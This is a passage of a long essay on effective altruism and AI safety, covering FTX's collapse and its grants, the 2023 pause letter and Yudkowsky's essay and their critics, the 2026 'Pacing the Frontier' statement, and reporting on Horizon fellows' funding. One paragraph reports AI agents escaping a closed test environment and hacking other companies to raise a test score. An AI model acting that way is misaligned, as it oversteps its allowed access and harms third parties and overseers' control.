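Leaders continued to praise Bankman-Fried in public long after the walkout. In a 2022 podcast MacAskill called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam". When Bankman-Fried was interested in joining Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, Musk texted MacAskill to ask whether he would vouch for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered "Very much so!" Articles about Bankman-Fried dwelt on his beanbag bed and Toyota Corolla, but he shared a $35 million penthouse in the Bahamas with nine colleagues, and Alameda paid for it.

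Some people inside the community knew that the frugal image was false. Commenting on the resignation letter from Beckstead and colleagues, someone from Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, recalled sending messages to object when others shared such articles. Only the theft came to light afterwards. This makes the praise harder to defend than the other choices. Someone who vouches for a donor claims to know that he is honest, which a charity does not do by accepting his cheque.

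Charities that took FTX's money knew that it came from a lightly regulated offshore business backed by some of the world's best-known investors. They did not know that FTX was passing customers' deposits to Alameda. The US Justice Department had already charged a crypto donor to the Centre for Effective Altruism, Ben Delo, over weak anti-money-laundering controls at his exchange, BitMEX. The Centre then promised a vetting policy for all its donors and hired a firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. It doesn't seem to have published what, if anything, the firm found about Bankman-Fried.

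Lightcone accepted a Future Fund grant even though its representative thought Bankman-Fried was a habitual liar. The representative's policy was to take money from people who seemed immoral if they gave it openly and willingly, because that left better donors' money for other projects. But when Lightcone needed a loan to buy property, it went to a different funder, partly to avoid long-term ties to FTX. Few other recipients have explained their reasoning in such detail.

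Reliance on one donor was the easiest risk to see in advance. All of the Future Fund's money depended on the price of cryptocurrency and the survival of one man's companies. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* reported that the fund had planned to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022. About 15% of the money it granted in the first few months went to AI projects. At that rate, they would have received between $15 million and $150 million that year, compared with the roughly $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

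The fund had been open about how fast it worked. FTX Future Fund (2022) reported in mid-2022 that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million since late February. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to recommend grants. Staff screened the recommendations, mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. They approved one grant in under 24 hours so that a law student could turn down a job at a law firm and work on biosecurity policy.

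Regrantors directed about $31 million, less than a quarter of the fund's money. Staff chose 25 grants themselves, worth about $73 million. AI safety depended more on regranting, the faster route, with regrantors recommending 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants and $11 million of the $20 million. Nothing revealed later is evidence of whether this was too fast. The failure was the donor's, and slower grantmaking would not have exposed him.

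### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

People who think the warning signs were plain can point to public evidence as well as the walkout. In September 2022, BNN Bloomberg (2022) described the conflict of interest in owning both FTX and Alameda, which was like owning both the New York Stock Exchange and Citadel Securities, a giant trading firm. ABI's *FTX Disclosed Related-Party Transactions but Didn't Name Names*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, describes odd items in FTX's own accounts. At the end of 2021, the company's largest asset was $1.2 billion owed by an unnamed related party, 44% of its total assets. That year it had also paid another unnamed related party $250 million, a quarter of its revenue, for "software royalties".

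The usual defence is that professionals with far more money at stake missed the fraud. More than 80 investors, including Sequoia, SoftBank and BlackRock, put in $1.8 billion. Two accounting firms audited FTX and its American arm. Nishad Singh, the FTX engineer who helped write the code that gave Alameda its special privileges, says he learned only in September 2022 that Alameda had spent billions in customer deposits. Singh later pleaded guilty to fraud charges, so his account deserves some suspicion, but many employees who were never charged were surprised too.

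That defence is weaker than it looks. Shroff and Reavis note that the investors did not insist on better governance, and that nobody asked the auditors to check FTX's internal controls. One investor remembered Bankman-Fried saying investors should "support him and observe". People who barely look will miss a good deal, so their failure is little evidence of what a careful person would have found.

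Investors also had less to lose from being careless. A venture capital fund expects some of its companies to fail and can lose its whole stake in one without much harm, whereas a charity that loses its main donor may have to lay off its staff. Effective altruists had also known Bankman-Fried personally for years and had heard about the walkout, which many investors probably had not.

But this doesn't mean they could have detected the fraud. Many start-ups have bad accounts, angry former employees and a difficult founder, but few steal billions of dollars. To illustrate how much the walkout should have counted, using invented numbers, suppose 2 in every 100 founders of crypto exchanges go on to commit a large fraud, and those founders are ten times as likely as the rest to have provoked a walkout over their honesty. The walkout would then raise the chance of fraud from 2% to about 17% (odds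 of 20 to 98).

On those numbers, a leader who knew all about the 2018 dispute and still believed that Bankman-Fried would never commit fraud would probably have been right. But a one-in-six chance of fraud is far too high for anyone to vouch for him without reservation, and too high for a charity to count on his future donations. The real figures are unknown, and someone who thought the dispute was an ordinary quarrel between founders would put the chance much lower.

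Not everyone had the same information. In the comments on the letter from Beckstead and colleagues, one person said they had asked leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2021 and been told that Alameda had gone through a hard break-up and that those who left felt cheated. The leaders did not mention poor financial controls. The Lightcone representative, by contrast, recalled hearing from almost everyone that Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people. The representative thought the people promoting him belonged mostly to other parts of the movement, particularly in Britain. None of those who passed on these warnings expected a fraud on this scale.

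### Detecting fraud or limiting dependence

Both sides of this argument often confuse whether effective altruists could have detected the fraud with whether they should have limited their dependence on Bankman-Fried and their praise for him. They probably could not have detected the fraud, since that would have required learning about FTX's private dealings. The second question depends mostly on things they already knew.

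A charity can limit its dependence on a donor without suspecting him of anything. The total value of all cryptocurrencies fell from $2.9 trillion in November 2021 to $926 billion in June 2022, and much of Bankman-Fried's fortune consisted of stakes in two crypto companies. Even an honest crypto billionaire could have gone broke that year. A cautious grantee would have hired people only with money that had already arrived and kept a reserve in case no more came. Waiting for the money would have delayed its projects, but that was a modest drawback compared with the risk.

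The scandal drew attention mainly to the question of fraud. TIME's headline and most of its reporting were about who had received warnings. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired a law firm to investigate, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. In *EV updates*, the charity acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern, but it did not publish further details of the investigation.

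Reporters had good reasons to look for people who might have known about the fraud. A missed warning has a date, a recipient and sometimes a document, and the criminal case kept attention on the fraud for more than a year. Relying too heavily on a donor is harder to turn into a story, because many people share the responsibility and it can happen without anyone lying.

Some critics did question effective altruism's dependence on wealthy donors. This was the main theme of Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Joshua Stein's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, which warned that the movement could end up as a playground for the rich. That criticism would have been equally valid a month before the bankruptcy. Semafor's reporters also mentioned the risks of relying heavily on people like Bankman-Fried, but they blamed the failure to see those risks more on human nature than on effective altruism. TIME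 asked why the movement's leaders kept promoting him. The Washington Post's editorial board, quoted in *WaPo Editorial Board*, considered the movement as a whole and concluded that one alleged fraudster did not discredit it. That seems right, but the movement may still have chosen its donors badly.

The former Alameda employee who disputed parts of TIME's account wanted the more practical step of checking donors by default, whether or not anyone had raised an alarm. Such checks would help with both problems. They might not have found the missing deposits, but someone would have had to write down how much the community stood to lose if FTX failed.

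AI safety still depends on a few donors. The fortune behind Coefficient Giving is much more secure than Bankman-Fried's was, so a sudden collapse is less likely. Still, if the main lesson the field took from FTX had been not to depend on so few donors, it might have found a wider range of them in the four years since. It may have had no other large donors to turn to.

### What became of the AI safety grants

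The largest figures for FTX's spending on AI are misleading. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*, a summary of New York Times reporting, puts the total given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations at more than $530 million, but $500 million of that was an investment in the AI company Anthropic, not a grant. The remainder is close to the $30 million the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety and to the estimated $32 million it had committed by August 2022.

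Nobody seems to have published how much of that money grantees received in total. Those who had been paid soon began to worry about clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's lawyers try to recover payments it made before it failed, in order to repay its creditors. Clawbacks can affect people who took the money in good faith and have already spent it.

Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (October 2023) reported that FTX's lawyers were seeking records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. That equals about a fifth of the $32 million. The request did not itself recover any money.

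Effective Ventures paid back $26,786,503, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. This was the largest well-documented repayment by an effective altruist organisation, but it should not count as AI safety money because the charity housed projects on many causes. Some of the repayment came from other donors, who had agreed to this use of their money.

Recipients of small grants mostly had less reason to fear being sued. A discussion in *habryka's quick takes* cites a court filing, according to which suing many of the smaller groups and people who had received FTX money through Effective Ventures would cost more than it was worth. The deadline for new claims in the American bankruptcy court passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, and FTX's lawyers appear not to have extended it. Anyone they had not sued by then was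 probably safe, unless that person had signed an agreement to allow more time. One recipient gave the whole grant to global poverty charities. Another, in New Zealand, was still waiting for a six-year limit there to run out.

Whether a grantee kept the money depended largely on the size of the grant and the cost of suing, not on the quality of the work. Hardly anyone has examined whether the research was worth funding. Reporters wanted to know where the money had come from and who had known, and FTX's lawyers wanted to recover it, so neither group needed to answer that question.

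In its mid-2022 report, the Future Fund was pleased with its regrantors and thought few of their grants looked clearly wasteful, but said it was too early to tell. It estimated that about 80% of the money they had given out went to grants its staff would probably have been happy to approve even without deferring so much to the regrantors' judgment. The fund was assessing its own work after only a few months. But it promised a more systematic review of grant quality once the trial ended in the autumn, and it was working on a standard way to estimate how much good each grant did per dollar.

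The fund assigned the trial's participants to two groups, partly at random. One group received their own budgets, while the other could only recommend grants through a simplified form. Comparing the results might have shown whether people choose better projects when they control a budget. The team resigned on 10 November, weeks after the trial was due to end, and no such comparison seems to have appeared. The scandal brought the donor much publicity and probably ended a routine review of the grants.

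The fund had already published lists of many of its grants, so someone else could still do part of that review. The largest AI grant made through a regrantor would be a sensible place to start. Ought, a research group, received $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. That was nearly half of all the AI money that regrantors gave out.

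## How critics defined what was wrong with the pause letter and the Time essay

The people behind the pause letter acted in public and wanted everyone to notice, unlike those whose private choices reporters revisited years later, after FTX's bankruptcy. Critics responded within days, before anyone could know what the letter would achieve, so they judged it mostly by its wording and the names attached to it.

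The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter is dated 22 March but was released on the 28th. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to agree on safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Other AI research could continue. The institute also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, require developers to pay for harm and fund safety research.

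The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page now shows 31,810, but Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that the total passed 50,000 within two months.

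Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought its signatories were asking for too little. In his TIME essay he wrote that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to reach GPT-4, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He argued that they would also have to succeed on the first attempt, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure.

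He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to say openly that they would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

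### The Stochastic Parrots authors

The first footnote of the pause letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter in a reply that the DAIR Institute published on 31 March. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, but argued that the rest of the letter overshadowed these.

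The critics wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. This was partly unfair, because the letter asks whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and it objects to unelected technology leaders making such decisions. But it doesn't mention the workers who filter disturbing content for AI companies, or the artists whose work those companies took without asking.

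The critics also objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, and so to trust the machine too much and blame it for harms that its builders caused. This claim about how readers react could be true even if the danger of extinction is real.

The critics disliked the letter's suggestion that society must "adapt" to AI because, they argued, companies were choosing to race for profit and laws could restrain them. Both sides wanted such laws. Their larger disagreement was over who should decide. The critics wanted migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers and others already affected by AI systems to have a say. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, and critics later expanded this charge into histories of the movement.

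The critics were most clearly right on their smallest point, which concerned a footnote in the pause letter. The footnote lists eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society has paused. The critics replied that eugenics had done real harm since the 19th century and that people still practised it.

The press quickly found other critics among the researchers cited in the same footnotes. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut said the institute had cited her work on how present-day AI could worsen risks such as climate change and nuclear war, and that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do so. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing people meant only that they supported a particular sentence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the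 institute had also cited, stood by the letter.

This fits Nyhan's account of how reporters and opponents work together. Journalists could easily find expert critics because the institute had published a list of experts without asking all of them whether they agreed.

### Elon Musk and the signatures

Musk's name attracted attention and suspicion. He had co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, and some people thought he wanted to slow a competitor down. Tegmark told Reuters that this was "quite hilarious" and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Reuters first called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to a major donor. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* puts the foundation's 2021 donation at about $4.2 million and calls the foundation the institute's largest listed donor that year. But the institute also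 received a $665 million cryptocurrency gift that year, roughly 160 times as much. Anyone who wanted to know whose money was behind the letter should have looked at that gift first, but Musk was far more famous.

The list of signatories also contained fakes. Pirate Wires reported that Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top before the press embargo lifted, so Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop work. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, confirmed that both signatures were false. Other false names included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some real signatories backed away from the letter.

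The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) blamed the false signatures on people who had shared the letter early and others who had added names maliciously. The institute had since improved its checks. The mistake was embarrassing for a group that wanted a verifiable pause, but it had no bearing on whether a pause was wise.

On the same page, the institute's staff answered the charge of hype. They wrote that they knew of no natural barrier to building AI that could match people at almost any task, though they might be wrong about how soon it would come. They also listed present harms, including discrimination and damage to the environment, and named laws on those harms that the institute had supported. This answered the ethics critics more fully than anything in the letter, but presumably far fewer people read the page than the letter.

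### Airstrikes

Coverage of Yudkowsky's essay soon turned to enforcement. Futurism quoted the sentence about airstrikes, and Vice said he thought nuclear war was preferable to advanced AI. That June, Marc Andreessen wrote in Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World* that the "Baptists", his name for sincere believers in the danger, were "already calling for physical violence". He was presumably referring to the airstrikes, and he gave these calls as a reason to question the believers' motives.

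By then Yudkowsky had already answered both readings, in notes of 30 and 31 March that accompany a copy of the essay. He wrote that every law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and that an honest writer admits this. Calling a treaty "violence" because its author was open about the force behind it would, he argued, only teach people to hide that force. He also denied proposing nuclear strikes, and said he meant that countries should be ready to bomb a datacentre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

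The essay's text supports Yudkowsky on nuclear strikes. Vice's version was more accurate, since he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Andreessen's phrase blurs the difference between a government enforcing a declared policy and a private person attacking someone. But Yudkowsky's comparison with ordinary law has a weakness, because treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and bombing a country that never signed is closer to an act of war than to an arrest. He partly conceded this when he called such bombing extraordinary, and he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent.

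Andreessen also made an argument that did not depend on the airstrikes. He wrote that after the 2008 financial crisis, reformers got a law that was supposed to restrain the big banks, but the banks ended up larger than before. His firm, a16z, published the general lesson that even when sincere reformers (the "Baptists") are right, self-interested companies use them as cover. Mitchell similarly complained that the letter's story about AI "benefits the supporters of FLI", although she and Andreessen wanted opposite policies.

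### Six months, and how to check them

Critics therefore examined the letter's wording, its signatories and the decision to publish it. Struckman and Kupiec may be right that almost every argument about a pause appeared somewhere in the following weeks, but there was much less sustained discussion of whether a six-month pause would help or how anyone could confirm that a laboratory had stopped.

Yudkowsky thought safety might take thirty years, in which case six months would be a sixtieth of the time researchers needed. The institute's staff hoped rival companies would use the break to start coordinating, but admitted that the regulations they wanted would take longer. When people worried that China or others might catch up, the staff replied that six months was too short for that. Six months might also have been too short to write and test safety protocols that every company would accept.

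Mitchell raised part of the verification problem when she told Reuters that nobody knew what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested a limit on the total computation used in training. OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not have calculated the limit. An inspector would also have needed to know who owned enough chips and whether they were training a new model or running an old one. The letter asked governments to start tracking large pools of computing power, but setting that up would have taken time, and until then a pause would have depended largely on trusting the companies to comply.

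*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper by AI governance researchers, proposes that developers pause when tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities. The calls for a moratorium did not link a pause to any such test. In an earlier survey of 51 experts, which the paper cites, 93% thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

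In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors repeated the ethics critics' charge that alarm about extinction is a distraction. They called it unconstructive and wanted people to discuss AI's actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge on 10,800 people in three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that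 differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller rise was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones whichever headlines they had read.

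One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third experiment was larger and had each participant rate every statement rather than one per category. It found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from chance, so the earlier drop was probably a fluke.

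These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least in the few minutes between reading the headlines and answering the questions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they provide little evidence about editors, funders or legislators. Newspapers have limited pages and parliaments have limited days, so one subject can still crowd out another, and the ethics critics could be right about institutions even if they are wrong about readers.

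Nobody seems to have tested the institutional claim as carefully. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps and finds several of them doubtful. For example, critics hold that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did raise investment, that would not mean anyone worked less on present harms. The Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO had used the pause letter to press governments for faster progress on AI ethics. That would be evidence against the distraction claim, but the institute had an interest in saying so.

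### Why experts signed

Critics and supporters tended to treat a signature as agreement. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked the signatories themselves. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, and the students spoke to 21 of them.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Many signed to get attention, particularly from regulators. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. They all agreed that development was moving too fast. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, the concentration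 of power and the environmental cost of large models, among other things. These are much the same harms that the Stochastic Parrots authors accused the letter of ignoring.

There were exceptions, such as James Koppel, who argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build powerful AI. The study was also a course paper with a small sample. Three-quarters of those contacted contributed nothing, and people who regretted signing may have been less willing to talk. Still, its findings fit those of a larger study at University College London, for which Karanam read thousands of AI researchers' answers about their concerns. Existential risk was the main concern for only 3%, though many of the others may have been worried about it too.

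If the 37 signatories are at all typical, the critics were wrong to infer a longtermist ideology from the list of names, and the institute could not fairly cite the list as evidence that experts feared extinction or thought a pause would work.

### Whether to speak out at all

People in the AI safety community argued less about the letter's footnotes than about whether Yudkowsky should have published his essay. Some feared that talk of airstrikes would lose them the trust of people inside AI companies who were sympathetic to safety. Others expected false alarms to make the public less willing to listen next time. Defenders replied that outsiders often found the danger intuitive and deserved to hear what a real ban would involve. They added that an extreme demand might make a moderate one look more reasonable. Within days a reporter had raised the subject at a White House press briefing, a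 kind of attention the community's private advisers had rarely received.

Much of the dispute depended on how likely people thought disaster was. Suppose a ban would halve the chance of extinction by AI but add five percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. Someone who puts extinction at 90% would expect the ban to cut that risk by 45 points, while someone who puts it at 2% would expect a cut of one point. Even if both consider the two disasters equally bad, the first should support the ban and the second should be appalled by it, and arguments about tone could not settle their disagreement.

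The institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures, now calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Setting conditions instead of a deadline avoids the argument over six months. The Decoder, reporting on the new statement, judged that the original letter had not affected the industry's pace. Reiner had thought in 2023 that companies had slowed down, but he admitted that nobody could know.

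### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had felt the breach "viscerally" and had paused some of OpenAI's training. One of the hacked companies was Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she criticised the pause letter. The incident weakens the old complaint that safety advocates exaggerated what AI systems could do.

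A week later, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on the day it was published, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. About a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous.

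The statement warns that companies may soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a coordinated slowdown would need, but it does not call for a pause. The signatories wanted someone to solve the verification problem, which most critics had overlooked in 2023 and the pause letter had left largely to others.

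The argument about candour also returned. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the choice of "pace" over "pause" and thought a demand to "stop" would have lost many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, called the statement progress but complained that it was "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring.

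Concluding from all this that the 2023 letter was right would be outcome bias. People who think a slowdown may be necessary in 2026 can consistently believe that one in 2023 would have achieved little, because the value of six months might have changed. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who used to think delay was pointless, but had seen AI agents speed up the best safety researchers so much that another half-year "might decide how this goes". On that view, the pause letter asked for the right thing too early. One could also argue that a pause in 2023 would have started the work on verification three years sooner.

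Opponents still questioned motives. Andreessen's theory seems to fit the new statement better than the old one, because the companies that might profit from regulation had openly endorsed the new one. It fits Jacob Coxon less well. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused the company and its rivals of "gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. By then more than 115 million people had viewed his post.

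Two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, also announced that they had left because of similar fears. President Trump called the warnings a hoax, according to the Free Press Journal, as a political campaign over AI safety was beginning. Coxon's loss of his shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't rebut Andreessen's argument that companies can use even sincere believers as cover.

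## How reporters and activists follow money and staff

People who suspect a hidden motive behind an open letter, as Andreessen did, tend to look at who paid its authors and where they used to work, because the text cannot prove why anyone wrote it.

Payments and jobs are much easier to investigate than research priorities. American foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, and board seats belong to named people. Readers need no expertise to wonder whether a researcher would contradict a donor. The field's heavy reliance on abstract theory, which several of its own experts regret, doesn't appear in any filing, and a reporter would have to understand the theory to judge whether relying on it was a mistake.

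An investigation usually begins with lists of grants. Funders publish many of these, and Manifund's free database, *Trace*, gathers AI safety grants from public sources and sorts them by funder and recipient. Tax returns fill some of the gaps, and campaign finance filings also help in an election year. Hashim and Irwin (2026) used these filings in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* to report that the accelerationists' political fund had received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds that back AI safety had become a major force in the midterms.

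The investigator then looks up the people involved. Staff pages give their previous employers, incorporation papers show who set a group up, and old accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum show who took an interest in the movement and when. Finally, the investigator connects everyone who has lived in the same house or shared a funder, an employer or a board.

### Politico and the Horizon fellows

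In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* followed the money and staff of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows such arrangements. The article was part of a series on effective altruism's influence that the reporter Brendan Bordelon began late that year.

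The records showed that Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows, and that Horizon's founders at first ran the programme as Open Philanthropy consultants. By October 2023 more than a dozen fellows had posts. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main allies on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' tasks.

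Politico also traced ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies. The funder had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior programme officers, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.

Horizon received a small share of the money Open Philanthropy spent in Washington. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, had received $97 million, more than thirty times the funding for the first fellows. The RAND Corporation, another think tank, received over $15 million in the spring of 2023 alone. Politico still led with the fellows, presumably because a named person in a senator's office makes a clearer story than a think tank's budget.

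The article's larger claim was that this network shifted lawmakers' attention from present dangers to remote ones, perhaps to the benefit of the leading AI companies. It relied mostly on critics to support this claim. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would promote licences that only big companies could afford. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, expected Congress to focus on AI only once and did not want it to use that chance on "speculative science fiction".

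Two others objected on ethical grounds. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said his organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He denied that anyone was acting for financial gain, and argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost rich companies the most. Both men pointed to other groups that pay for congressional fellows. Young's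 office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a semiconductor law.

Two documents were harder to reconcile with Zwetsloot's account. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy updated a Google document under which the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so it doesn't flatly contradict Zwetsloot. That language no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

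The other document was an email that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, sent on 19 April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the plan was not yet final.

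Alstott's email is good evidence that someone at an organisation that received Open Philanthropy money was quietly promoting licences. It is not evidence that Open Philanthropy asked him to, and it has no direct connection to Horizon. The article's own facts also only partly support the theory that the network served AI companies. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed them that June.

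Politico did not compare the bills of senators who had Horizon fellows with those of similar senators who had none. That comparison would have been the most direct test of the fellows' influence, and nobody seems to have made it since.

Other writers soon made stronger claims. Within days Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Politico had found many of the fellows' job placements on Horizon's own website. Lazzaro mentioned neither Horizon nor the two organisations' replies. But she also asked how much influence the whole technology industry buys, and noted that five big companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, apparently a later article in Politico's series, described a "small army" of effective altruists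 in the capital and reported that some observers saw the movement as a cult.

### The Washington Examiner looks again

The phrase "small army" appeared again on 6 November 2025, this time describing Horizon's fellows, in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Robert Schmad, a reporter at the conservative outlet, also repeated Stretton's complaint that the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress, but did not tell readers that the complaint was two years old.

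The critics in Politico's reporting had earlier worried about licences, but Schmad was interested in export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. Schmad asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, but Banks's office did not respond. Banks could easily have wanted such a bill anyway, since national security hawks also tend to favour export controls.

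Schmad reported several facts that count against a simple partisan story. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. Some fellows had published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI.

His most useful discovery was in records showing that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. This answered at least part of a question Politico had asked that October. Zwetsloot had told Politico that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when asked how much of its funding still came from there.

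Horizon also received millions through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where wealthy people hold accounts and recommend gifts that the foundation makes in its own name. Donors who give this way can stay anonymous, so reporters who follow the money learn most about donors who disclose their giving.

### Humans First

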